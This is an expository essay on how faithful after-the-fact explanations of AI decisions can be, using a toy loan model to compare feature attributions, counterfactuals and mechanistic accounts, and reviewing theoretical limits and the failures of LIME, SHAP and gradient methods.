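# How accurate after-the-fact explanations of AI decisions can be, and at what level of abstraction they serve best

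## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would make it accurate?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI system's decision, produced afterward because people cannot read the system's workings directly. A bank may want one to give an applicant whose loan its model refused, and an engineer may want one to help her correct a mistake. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli et al., 2025) describes the common arrangement, in which one system makes the decision and a separate algorithm generates the explanation. This arrangement does not guarantee that the explanation is accurate.

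People wanted explanations of AI decisions before the present methods existed. MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a sizeable explanation component. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separated models that people can follow directly from explanations added afterwards. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still builds on this scheme.

### Why nobody can read a trained network

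A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers that describe the input, such as an applicant's income or the pixels of a photograph, pass through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them bit by bit until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

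Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that after training its makers can inspect every weight and operation. Yet they knew of nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog. What the network has learned is stored in millions of weights, and there may be no short way to describe it. Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, and any short list of rules leaves out much that matters for playing well.

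Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the models. ResNet, an image classifier that is small by present standards, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018).

Researchers have recently become more hopeful about interpreting individual neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that people can now understand most single neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. But the number of neurons is still a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model must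 keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) for its predictions to stay almost the same. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as models got larger, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So even with a clear label on every neuron, someone would have to work out what the neurons did together and explain it in a form a person can understand.

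Some models can be understood without a post-hoc explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve the word "interpretable" for models whose designers specify the decision logic explicitly and keep it to a human scale. A short decision tree would be an example. They prefer such models where feasible, and note that large language models have no known equivalent. The type of model does not guarantee that people can follow it. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time, and a deep decision tree or a long list of rules can do worse on it than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, would treat "readable by design" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Some researchers regarded attention, the component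 of a language model that weights the parts of a text, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on this.

### One refusal, explained six ways

Take a lender whose model considers three facts about an applicant: whether income is high (I), whether debt is low (D), and whether the applicant is a long-standing customer (T). The model approves if income is high and debt is low, or if the applicant is a long-standing customer:

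f = (I and D) or T

There are eight possible applicants.

| Income high (I) | Debt low (D) | Long-standing customer (T) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

In this form the model is easy to read. But suppose the lender trained a neural network that computes exactly this function, and the lender's staff see only its weights, so they need an explanation. The reader can use the formula to check any explanation the staff propose, which nobody can do with a real model.

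Someone with a high income, high debt and no history with the lender now applies, and the model rejects the application. How could the staff explain the rejection?

One possible explanation is a feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for its share in the decision. These shares are only meaningful relative to a baseline, or reference input. If the baseline is an approved applicant with all three advantages, the refused applicant differs from it in debt and customer history. Neither difference alone would change the approval to a refusal, but together they do. A method that splits the effect evenly between them therefore gives income 0, debt −½ and customer history −½.

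They could fit a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates the complex one. One such model is the rule "approve long-standing customers and refuse everyone else", which gives the same decision as the network for seven of the eight applicants, including this one.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant would have been approved if their debt had been low, or if they had been a long-standing customer with the same income and debt. Both counterfactuals are true, so someone has to choose which one the applicant hears. Martens and colleagues worry about that choice. In one of their examples, a lender offers a counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan size, but deliberately withholds another, that the same applicant would have been approved as a man.

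A concept-level explanation uses terms that are not among the inputs. High income and low debt together amount to something like ability to repay, so the staff might report that the applicant showed neither ability to repay nor a record with the lender.

Explaining the internal mechanism requires looking inside the network. Suppose one neuron computes I + D − 1.5, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and switches on, sending a 1, only if the result is above zero. A final neuron adds that signal to T, subtracts 0.5, and approves if the result is above zero. For this applicant, the first neuron computes 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and stays off. The mechanistic explanation is that the neuron for "high income with low debt" stayed off and customer history added nothing.

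The last kind of explanation is a verbal reason, such as "We declined your application because your existing debts are too high," which a clerk or a language model could write. A language model's verbal explanation of its own answer is called a self-explanation. A verbal reason sounds like the other explanations but may have a quite different origin. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses moves in a game and another learns to put strategies into words from human players' explanations. The second model's sentences may sound right without describing how the first model chose.

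Not everyone would call all six post-hoc explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues include the analysis of internal computations in that category. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat it as a separate kind because it aims to uncover a structure already present in the network, whereas post-hoc methods may produce an explanation that only happens to fit. The aims do differ, but an explanation of the mechanism is also given after the fact and can also be wrong.

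The six also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. The counterfactual about debt is local, while the surrogate rule covers all eight applicants. Local explanations are easily mistaken for global ones. Low debt would have secured approval for this applicant, but the third row of the table shows that it does not always do so.

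### Three meanings of "accurate"

Suppose the staff tell the applicant that the model rejected the application because of unstable employment. The applicant may well accept this, since lenders do care about employment, but the model has no employment input. Martens and colleagues use nearly this case as their example of an unfaithful explanation.

That explanation has plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, worse than an obviously bad one. People's approval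 also can't show that an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and so perform better, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

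Faithfulness covers two things, the first of which is how well the explanation matches the model's outputs. The surrogate rule about long-standing customers matches the model in seven out of eight cases, but an applicant who believed it would wrongly conclude that paying off the debt is pointless.

The other is a match with the process that produced the outputs, and an explanation can fail here even if it matches every output. Call the lender's network, described above, network A. Network B has two inner neurons. One switches on if income is high or the customer is long-standing, the other if debt is low or the customer is long-standing, and B approves only if both are on. In symbols, B computes (I or T) and (D or T), which is equivalent to (I and D) or T, so the two networks agree on all eight applicants. But they reach their decisions differently. In B, the refused applicant passes an income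 check and fails a debt check. A has no separate checks, only one neuron for the combination, which B lacks, so the mechanistic explanation from A is false of B.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two standards behavioural faithfulness and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match, so that the values it predicts at each layer are close to the actual values of the network's neurons. A description of A, offered as a description of B, fully meets the behavioural standard but fails the explanatory one.

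The applicant has little reason to care whether A or B is the real process, since every counterfactual comes out the same under both, but an engineer does. Suppose the lender decides that a long history as a customer may make up for a low income but not for high debt. In B, the engineer can make this change by cutting one connection, from customer history to the debt check, while no single cut in A would achieve it. The difference also matters for untested inputs. With eight applicants, one can check them all, but a real model has far too many possible inputs for that, and agreement on the tested ones is weaker evidence about the rest if the explanation gets the process wrong.

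Much of the research nonetheless treats the two standards as one. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They described this assumption but left its merits for later discussion. Networks A and B are a counterexample. A test built on the assumption would give a method a lower score for describing each network correctly, because the two descriptions differ.

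Both standards concern the model rather than the world. Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A faithful explanation answers only the first question. If the model relies on something foolish, a faithful explanation has to include it.

### The explanation that is always faithful

A full trace of the model's computation is an explanation that meets every standard of faithfulness, and it is always available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that such a trace amounts to a formal proof that the model gives this output for this input. For the refused applicant in network A, the trace has two steps. The inner neuron computes 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and stays off. The final neuron then computes 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the model refuses the applicant.

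A trace that short is readable, though not very informative. A trace of ResNet processing one picture would have some 10 billion steps, and a person checking one step per second would need more than three hundred years. The trace would still cover only that one case. The two-line trace above does not show what would have happened with lower debt, which is probably what the applicant wants to know. To find that out, someone has to understand the calculation or run it again with a different input.

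An explanation can be as accurate as possible and still explain almost nothing. According to Gilpin and colleagues, the most accurate descriptions are generally hard for people to interpret, while the easiest to interpret often have little predictive power. Even a short, faithful explanation can be useless. For example, "A long-standing customer would have got the loan" is true of the lender's model but doesn't help someone who needs the money this month. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is necessary in most cases but rarely enough.

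If a full trace is ruled out, any usable explanation of a large model will omit something. This raises three questions: how wrong such explanations have to be, how wrong the ones people use are, and how to measure the error. The second is already a practical concern. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

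The remaining question is whether an explanation should describe inputs, concepts, neurons or reasons. Lillicrap and Kording thought there might be an intermediate language people could use to describe what trained networks do, but admitted they could not supply it. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to decompose networks completely into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its priorities, partly towards describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

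## Must an explanation that is simpler than the model be wrong somewhere?

A usable explanation of a large model leaves something out, but that doesn't make it wrong. "You would have been approved if your debt had been low" omits most of the lender's model and is still true. Whether simplifying a model forces mistakes depends on what counts as simple and how much the explanation has to cover. Some impossibility results apply only to feature attribution, but two recent papers derive limits meant to hold for any explanation method.

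### Measuring simplicity

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a given function. A function that returns the last digit of any number needs only a very short program, but a table of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the table itself. Switching programming languages changes the measure by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another with an interpreter added, and the interpreter is the same length for every function. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity.

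For something as small as the loan model, that fixed amount is far larger than everything else. In the loan examples below, a "simpler" explanation is a formula with fewer conditions.

Kolmogorov complexity measures what a model decides, regardless of how it computes the decision. Suppose the lender's network has a million weights but still computes (I and D) or T. Its complexity is then that of the short formula, which accounts perfectly for its decisions but not for how it reaches them. So "simpler than the model" has to mean simpler than the shortest possible description of the model's behaviour, and a huge network may have a short description that nobody has found.

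The measure also ignores running time. Rao takes it to correspond to the least mental effort needed to understand a function, but a short program can play Go perfectly by searching every possible continuation. That program would never finish in practice, and reading it would not help anyone choose a move. A function can therefore be simple by this measure and still be beyond human understanding, so limits based on Kolmogorov complexity are, if anything, too lenient.

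### The least possible error

Rao defines an explanation as a function g that takes the same inputs as the model f and gives outputs of the same kind. The explanation error function is then

ε(k) = the least error of any explanation g with complexity at most k

Raising k never increases this error, because the higher limit still allows all the simpler explanations. Rao proves that any explanation simpler than the model disagrees with it on at least one input, and calls this result the complexity gap theorem.

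The proof is short. If the explanation g agreed with the model f on every input, the program for g would also be a program for f, so f could not be more complex than g. This makes the theorem hard to dispute, but also close to a restatement of the definition. It shows only that g and f disagree on at least one input.

Rao uses two measures of error, which give different weight to a single disagreement between the explanation and the model. Worst-case error is the largest disagreement on any input. Expected error is the average disagreement, with each input weighted by how often it occurs.

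The rule "approve if income is high and debt is low" ignores customer history, which the loan model uses. It disagrees with the model on three of the eight possible inputs, those for long-standing customers who lack a high income, low debt or both. If a disagreement counts as 1 and an agreement as 0, the worst-case error is 1, the highest possible. But if only 2% of applicants are long-standing customers, the expected error is at most 0.02.

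The surrogate rule that approves only long-standing customers is wrong on just one of the eight possible inputs, the newcomer with a high income and low debt. But if 40% of applicants fit that description, the rule is wrong about 40% of applicants. It would then be wrong about far more applicants than the income-and-debt rule, even though it is wrong about fewer kinds of applicant.

An expected error of 2% also doesn't show which customers the explanation gets wrong. The income-and-debt rule is wrong about every customer whose history alone secured the loan. Although the rule is at least 98% accurate, an auditor could not use it to find out whether the lender favours existing customers.

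### Inputs that never occur

Rao states that an explanation simpler than the model always has worst-case and expected errors above zero. This is right for worst-case error but wrong as stated for expected error.

Suppose the lender opened last month and has no long-standing customers. The income-and-debt rule then agrees with the model on every actual applicant, so its expected error is zero even though it is simpler than the model. Rao's proof is meant to cover such cases. It adds a correction to the simpler function for the inputs that never occur, and concludes that the result would describe f in fewer bits than the shortest description of f, which is a contradiction. But the correction also takes bits to describe. Here the correction is "or if the applicant is a long-standing customer", which is exactly the part the simple rule left out, so there is no saving and no contradiction.

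The strict result does hold if every input has positive probability. There are only finitely many programs of at most k bits, so one of them achieves the least error. If that error were zero, the program would agree with f on every input, which the complexity gap theorem rules out.

Real models seldom meet that condition in any meaningful way. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, and nobody will submit such an image to a classifier, so an explanation can be wrong about all of these images without practical consequence. But this holds only while the model keeps receiving the same kinds of input. In a few years the new lender will have long-standing customers, and an explanation that was right about every earlier applicant will be wrong about some of these customers.

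### How quickly the difficulty grows

Rao's general bound on the size of the error is weak. It guarantees only that the worst-case error is at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a yes/no model, that again means at least one disagreement. For a model that outputs a probability of default, two outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the bound is zero. The bound is also the same whether the explanation is ten bits too simple or ten million. Rao states elsewhere that the error grows as a power of the model's complexity, but this cannot be true of yes/no decisions, where the error never exceeds 1.

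Stronger bounds require assumptions about the model. Imagine a decision table for 20 yes/no facts, with just over a million rows, each filled in by a coin toss. Rao's counting argument shows that any explanation shorter than about 18% of the table is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, because there are too few short programs for any of them to match a typical random table on more than three quarters of its rows. Rao makes the same claim for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is an overstatement, because one could store three quarters of the rows, give the more common answer for the rest, and be wrong on at most an eighth. Unlike a random table, a trained model has patterns, or it would fail on new cases, so this result is a poor guide to trained models.

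Smooth models are more realistic. Rao considers Lipschitz functions, whose output changes no faster than a fixed rate L as the inputs change. One way to explain such a model is to scale each input to run from 0 to 1, divide the input space into small cubes, and record one output per cube in a table. If the explanation may be off by at most δ, the length of the table grows roughly as (L/δ)^d, which is exponential in the number of inputs, d. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, three inputs need 729 cubes and ten need about 1.1 trillion.

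That is an upper bound, so a table of this size is enough, but a much shorter explanation may also be enough. For example, a model that multiplies each of ten inputs by a fixed weight and adds the results is also smooth, and ten numbers describe it completely. Rao presents a lower bound to show that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but when solved for the explanation's length, that bound grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

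A different argument shows that, for the hardest smooth functions, the length of an accurate explanation must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a ten-input space is divided into 4^10 cubes, about a million, and a coin toss for each cube decides whether the output rises or dips by 0.12 at its centre. An explanation accurate to within 0.1 has to get every toss right, so for nearly all such functions it needs about a million bits. The argument does not establish whether any trained model resembles these functions.

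The task can be easier because data rarely fill the whole space of possible inputs, and Rao shows that expected error depends on the dimension of the data. If a model takes 1,000 inputs but the actual cases lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 rather than 1,000.

The explanation can also cover fewer cases. For example, it might cover only the refused applicant, who has a high income, high debt and no history with the lender, and the three possible applicants who each differ from this one in a single respect. The rule "Approve if debt is low or the applicant is a long-standing customer" is right about all four and has two conditions, while the full model has three. The rule fails outside this group because it would approve a newcomer with low debt and a low income, whom the model refuses.

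Rao proves that the best local explanation of a given complexity is at least as accurate as the best global one. Rao also claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood it covers. The proof works if the neighbourhood is so small that the model's output barely changes within it, because the output at the centre is then a sufficient explanation. Rao divides a larger neighbourhood into pieces but does not count the bits needed to store an output for each piece, and the number of pieces again grows exponentially with the number of inputs. So the proof guarantees the saving in length only where the explanation amounts to "the score stays about the same near here", which gives little help to an applicant who wants to change their score.

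A more accurate explanation does not always need to be longer. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and Mansour (2024) studied how well decision trees built from a fixed class of simple yes/no questions can approximate a yes/no classification. They proved that if even a weak limit on the complexity of the trees can be guaranteed in advance, then trees of some constant depth are enough for any level of accuracy and any distribution of inputs. Trees of that depth could still be too large for a person to follow.

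### The difficulty of the task

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add something that Rao leaves out, which is how hard the model's task is. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The AI works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour.

Dropping one condition can make the others easy to meet. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Suzuki and Wang describe a chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI". It has a short and perfect explanation but performs terribly. A system whose only task is to repeat the user's prompt performs perfectly and has a one-line explanation, because its environment is trivial. The source code and weights of a good chatbot are a completely faithful explanation of it, but nobody can read them.

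The theorem behind this is an inequality. Leaving aside logarithmic terms and a constant, the AI's expected log perplexity plus the expected length of a completely faithful explanation is at least the expected conditional complexity of the environment. In full:

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

Here X is an input, Y is the desired output, and E is an average over the cases that occur.

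Log perplexity measures the AI's performance. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of Q(Y|X), the probability that the AI assigns to the desired output, and lower is better. An AI that gives the desired output a probability of 1/2 scores one bit, and one that gives it 1/1024 scores ten bits.

The explanation e describes the AI's behaviour on input X. It has |e| characters, each taking at most L bits (7 for plain English text in ASCII), so its length is roughly L|e| bits. Suzuki and Wang count e as completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to compute the AI's probability for every possible output, to any precision.

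C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. The constant c is the same for every AI, input and output.

The inequality follows from a way of compressing outputs. A completely faithful explanation gives the AI's probabilities, which can be used to assign short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones. The code for Y then takes about as many bits as Y's log perplexity. Together, the explanation and the code form a program that produces Y from X, so their combined length must be at least C(Y|X), the length of the shortest such program. The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

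Suzuki and Wang use length in the inequality instead of interpretability, because interpretability has no agreed mathematical definition. An explanation has to be short enough to read, and ruling out one requirement is enough to prove that something is impossible. They estimate that someone reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits a year. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, take up 28 billion bits even when compressed to four bits each, so reading them at that rate would take about seven years.

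A long text can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" written out a million times. Suzuki and Wang answer this objection by noting that such a text has a short equivalent, which their inequality also rules out. A long explanation with no shorter equivalent is unreadable, but a short program can still explain very little, as the Go program does.

The inequality is sound, but it requires much less than the four-way conflict suggests. A program can always produce an answer by storing and printing it, so C(Y|X) is never much more than the answer's length. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation of an AI's behaviour on one input to be much longer than the AI's answer. For a chatbot reply of 500 words, the required length is at most about 500 words, which anyone can read. For a loan decision, it is at most one bit, which is negligible next to the inequality's constant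 term.

Suzuki and Wang extend the result to global explanations, which must be at least about as long as any local one. The resulting bound is no stronger than the bound for the single input that needs the longest explanation. It does not prove that a completely faithful global explanation of a large language model must be enormous, though it may well have to be. The bound can be higher if the network's internal values count as part of its output, which their framework permits, because these values take up far more space than the answer.

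A short explanation can be enough even when the environment is unpredictable. If the task is to predict coin tosses, "heads and tails are equally likely" completely describes the best possible AI, and its log perplexity accounts for the whole right-hand side. Only regularities that take a long program to state can require a long explanation. Suzuki and Wang say there is little hope of calculating E[C(Y|X)] for a real environment. They hypothesize that it is large, and point out that computers wrote text poorly until large language models arrived.

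They also admit that their theorem covers only complete faithfulness, so it does not apply to an explanation that is right in 99.9% of cases. They advise explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will never be completely faithful. This advice is sensible, but the size of current models supports it better than the inequality does.

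### Is explainable AI impossible to regulate for?

Rao draws the bolder conclusion that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error all at once. They would have to limit the complexity of models, tolerate some error, or accept explanations that people can't understand.

An unrestricted model can be more complex than anything a person could understand, in which case any explanation a person could understand has some error. According to Rao, this error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity widens. That last step fails because the bound it relies on does not grow with the gap. Suppose the lender keeps its present model for nearly everyone but adds a very complicated procedure for one applicant in a million. The model's complexity can now increase without limit, yet (I and D) or T is still right about at least 999,999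 applicants in every million. Rao's claim does hold for yes/no decisions if "negligible" refers to worst-case error, but that standard treats an explanation that is wrong in one case in a billion as a total failure.

For a particular model, a rule that sets both a maximum complexity and a maximum error for explanations may be impossible to satisfy. A regulator who demands "full explainability" without stating a tolerance is asking for zero error, which no readable explanation of a complex model can achieve. Rao recommends that regulators specify the acceptable error, the acceptable complexity, the purpose the explanation must serve, and the inputs it must cover. This would be an improvement, but nobody can calculate in general which combinations are feasible, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so regulators would have to test actual explanations.

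Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contradict itself, since it requires a system to be transparent enough for users to "interpret the system's output" while staying accurate. But interpreting an output does not require a simple function that reproduces the model on every input. The lender can truthfully tell the refused applicant that low debt would have changed the decision. That statement is much simpler than the model, and it is not wrong about other applicants because it is not about them.

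## How do explanations that score input features go wrong?

The most widely used explanation tools score every input, rather than stating that a change to one input, such as low debt, would have changed the decision. A score is positive if the input pushed the model's output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Each method defines an input's share differently. For several popular methods, a score does not predict what would happen if the input changed, though people tend to read it that way.

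### How the methods compute a score

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a small surrogate model around one decision. LIME describes the input in terms a person can follow, such as which words a text contains. It then makes many altered copies, for instance by deleting words, and runs the model on each. Copies closer to the original get more weight. Finally, LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs and reports the coefficients. In symbols, it looks for the formula g, with at most K features, that minimises

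Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−d(z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, d(z) is its distance from the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

The lender's model has only eight possible applicants, so LIME can use all of them. The refused applicant has a high income, high debt and no history with the lender (I = 1, D = 0, T = 0). If each difference from this applicant halves a case's weight, the best fit is roughly −0.07 + 0.22 I + 0.44 D + 0.78 T. Other widths give other coefficients:

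| Weight lost per difference | Income | Low debt | Customer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| half | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| nine tenths | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

In the top row income matters as much as debt, and in the bottom row it hardly matters. The bottom row is the better guide for this applicant, because changing income alone would not affect the decision, while changing either of the other two features would reverse it. But if inputs vary continuously, a neighbourhood can be too narrow to contain any change of decision. The limit on features also matters, since with K = 1 LIME would keep customer history and leave out debt.

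Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. LIME also usually draws its copies at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

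LIME can still find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern in the dataset that would not hold elsewhere.

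SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Start with a baseline applicant and switch the features, one at a time, to the values of the applicant whose decision needs explaining. Record how much each switch changes the output, then average over every possible order of switching. For feature j out of p features:

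φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. Three features can be ordered in six ways, but twenty can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion, so software usually estimates the average from a sample.

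Gradient methods look at how quickly the output changes as one input changes slightly, written ∂f/∂xⱼ. The neurons of the lender's network A switch abruptly, so a tiny change in debt has no effect and all its gradients are zero for this applicant. The methods need an output that varies smoothly, such as the score

s = ID + T − IDT

This function equals the decision for all eight applicants and fills in the values between them. For the refused applicant, the gradients are 0 for income, 1 for debt and 1 for customer history, which correctly shows that changing either debt or customer history alone would secure the loan. A variant called gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the input's value, gives 0 for all three features because debt and customer history have the value 0 and income has a gradient of 0.

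Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added, which makes the result less erratic.

### One refusal, three correct accounts

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both depend on the baseline. Suppose the lender's staff compare the refused applicant with an approved newcomer who has a high income and low debt (1, 1, 0). The two differ only in debt, so debt gets −1 and the other features get 0.

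They could instead choose an approved long-standing customer with a low income and high debt (0, 0, 1). Switching income to high changes nothing, and switching to a short customer history turns approval into refusal. The order of the two switches doesn't matter. The short history therefore gets −1, and debt gets 0 because both applicants have high debt.

The model also refuses a newcomer with a low income and low debt (0, 1, 0). If income switches first, the decision changes from refusal to approval, so income gets +1. The switch to high debt then changes it back to refusal, so debt gets −1. If debt switches first, neither switch changes the decision, so both get 0. The averages are +½ for income and −½ for debt.

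| Baseline | Income | Debt | Customer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), approved | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1), approved | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0), refused | +½ | −½ | 0 |

Depending on the row, debt was the whole reason for the refusal, no part of it, or a factor that cancelled out the benefit of a high income. All three accounts are correct by the method's definition, because each compares this applicant with a different person. But they are misleading as predictions of what the model would do if an input changed. In the second row debt scores 0, yet low debt would have got this applicant the loan. In the third row income scores +½, yet the model would still have refused this applicant if their income had been low.

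SHAP usually averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. This avoids arbitrarily choosing one person as the baseline, but it makes the scores depend on who else is in the data. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the refused applicant gets about +0.08 for income, −0.29 for debt and −0.42 for customer history. Customer history looks considerably more important than debt, although changing either one alone would have reversed the decision. If the lender has just opened and the data contain no long-standing customers, customer history gets exactly 0, even though the model, the applicant and the decision are the same.

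### Too many true counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations don't score features, but one decision often has many such explanations. The model approves five of the seven other possible applicants, so this refusal has five true counterfactuals. Dropping those that include an unnecessary change leaves the familiar two, about debt and customer history.

In larger models, asking for the smallest change may not narrow the choice of counterfactual much. If a lender checks twenty yes/no facts and approves anyone with at least ten in their favour, an applicant with five could qualify by changing any five of the other fifteen. That gives 3,003 different counterfactuals, all true and all the same size.

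Some software therefore offers several counterfactuals. In their typology of explanation failures, *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) noted that a varied set can contain contradictory recommendations, which may confuse people or lead them to reject the explanation. One counterfactual might be a smaller loan and another a larger loan secured on a house. Both can be true of the model, but which one is useful depends on what the applicant can do, and the model has no information about that.

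The baselines in the table above raise the same problem, since choosing (1, 1, 0) amounts to choosing the counterfactual about debt. The staff can defend that choice if the applicant wants to know how their application differs from those of successful newcomers, but the method doesn't determine which baseline to use.

### What a score cannot tell you about the model

The failures above come from one very small model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result about methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline:

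Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(baseline)]

A feature-scoring method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

These properties guarantee little, as a model with a single input shows. Suppose a credit score depends only on income, and is 0.3 at the baseline income of £20,000 and 0.5 at the applicant's income of £40,000. Completeness requires income to get the whole difference, +0.2. In one model, the credit score might rise steadily with income. In another, it might peak at £35,000 and then keep falling past 0.5 at £40,000. A pay rise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second, but income gets +0.2 under both.

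Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any number of features. Choose any behaviour near the input and any score for the feature, and some model has both. It follows that no rule for inferring the behaviour from the score can guarantee better results than guessing:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the rule has to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as income rises. Specificity is the rule's chance of being right about the model it gets wrong most often among those whose output rises. Sensitivity is defined the same way for models whose output falls. A coin toss gets ½ for each, which already reaches the limit.

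The theorem assumes that the family of possible models includes functions made of a few straight pieces, as the family of neural networks does, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It does not apply if the model is known to be linear. Its proof covers continuous inputs, so it does not directly cover a model whose inputs are three yes/no facts.

The theorem's main weakness is that it concerns the worst case. A rule that gave correct answers for 99% of the models people actually train would still fail this standard. Bilodeau and colleagues partly addressed this with a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, in which a varies at random. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score gave the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time but less than half, which is poor but better than guessing.

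Their experiments are therefore more important for practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets (five tabular and three image) and explained twenty examples per network. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked these predictions by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The choice of baseline affected how well Integrated Gradients did, and nobody could have known beforehand which baseline would work better.

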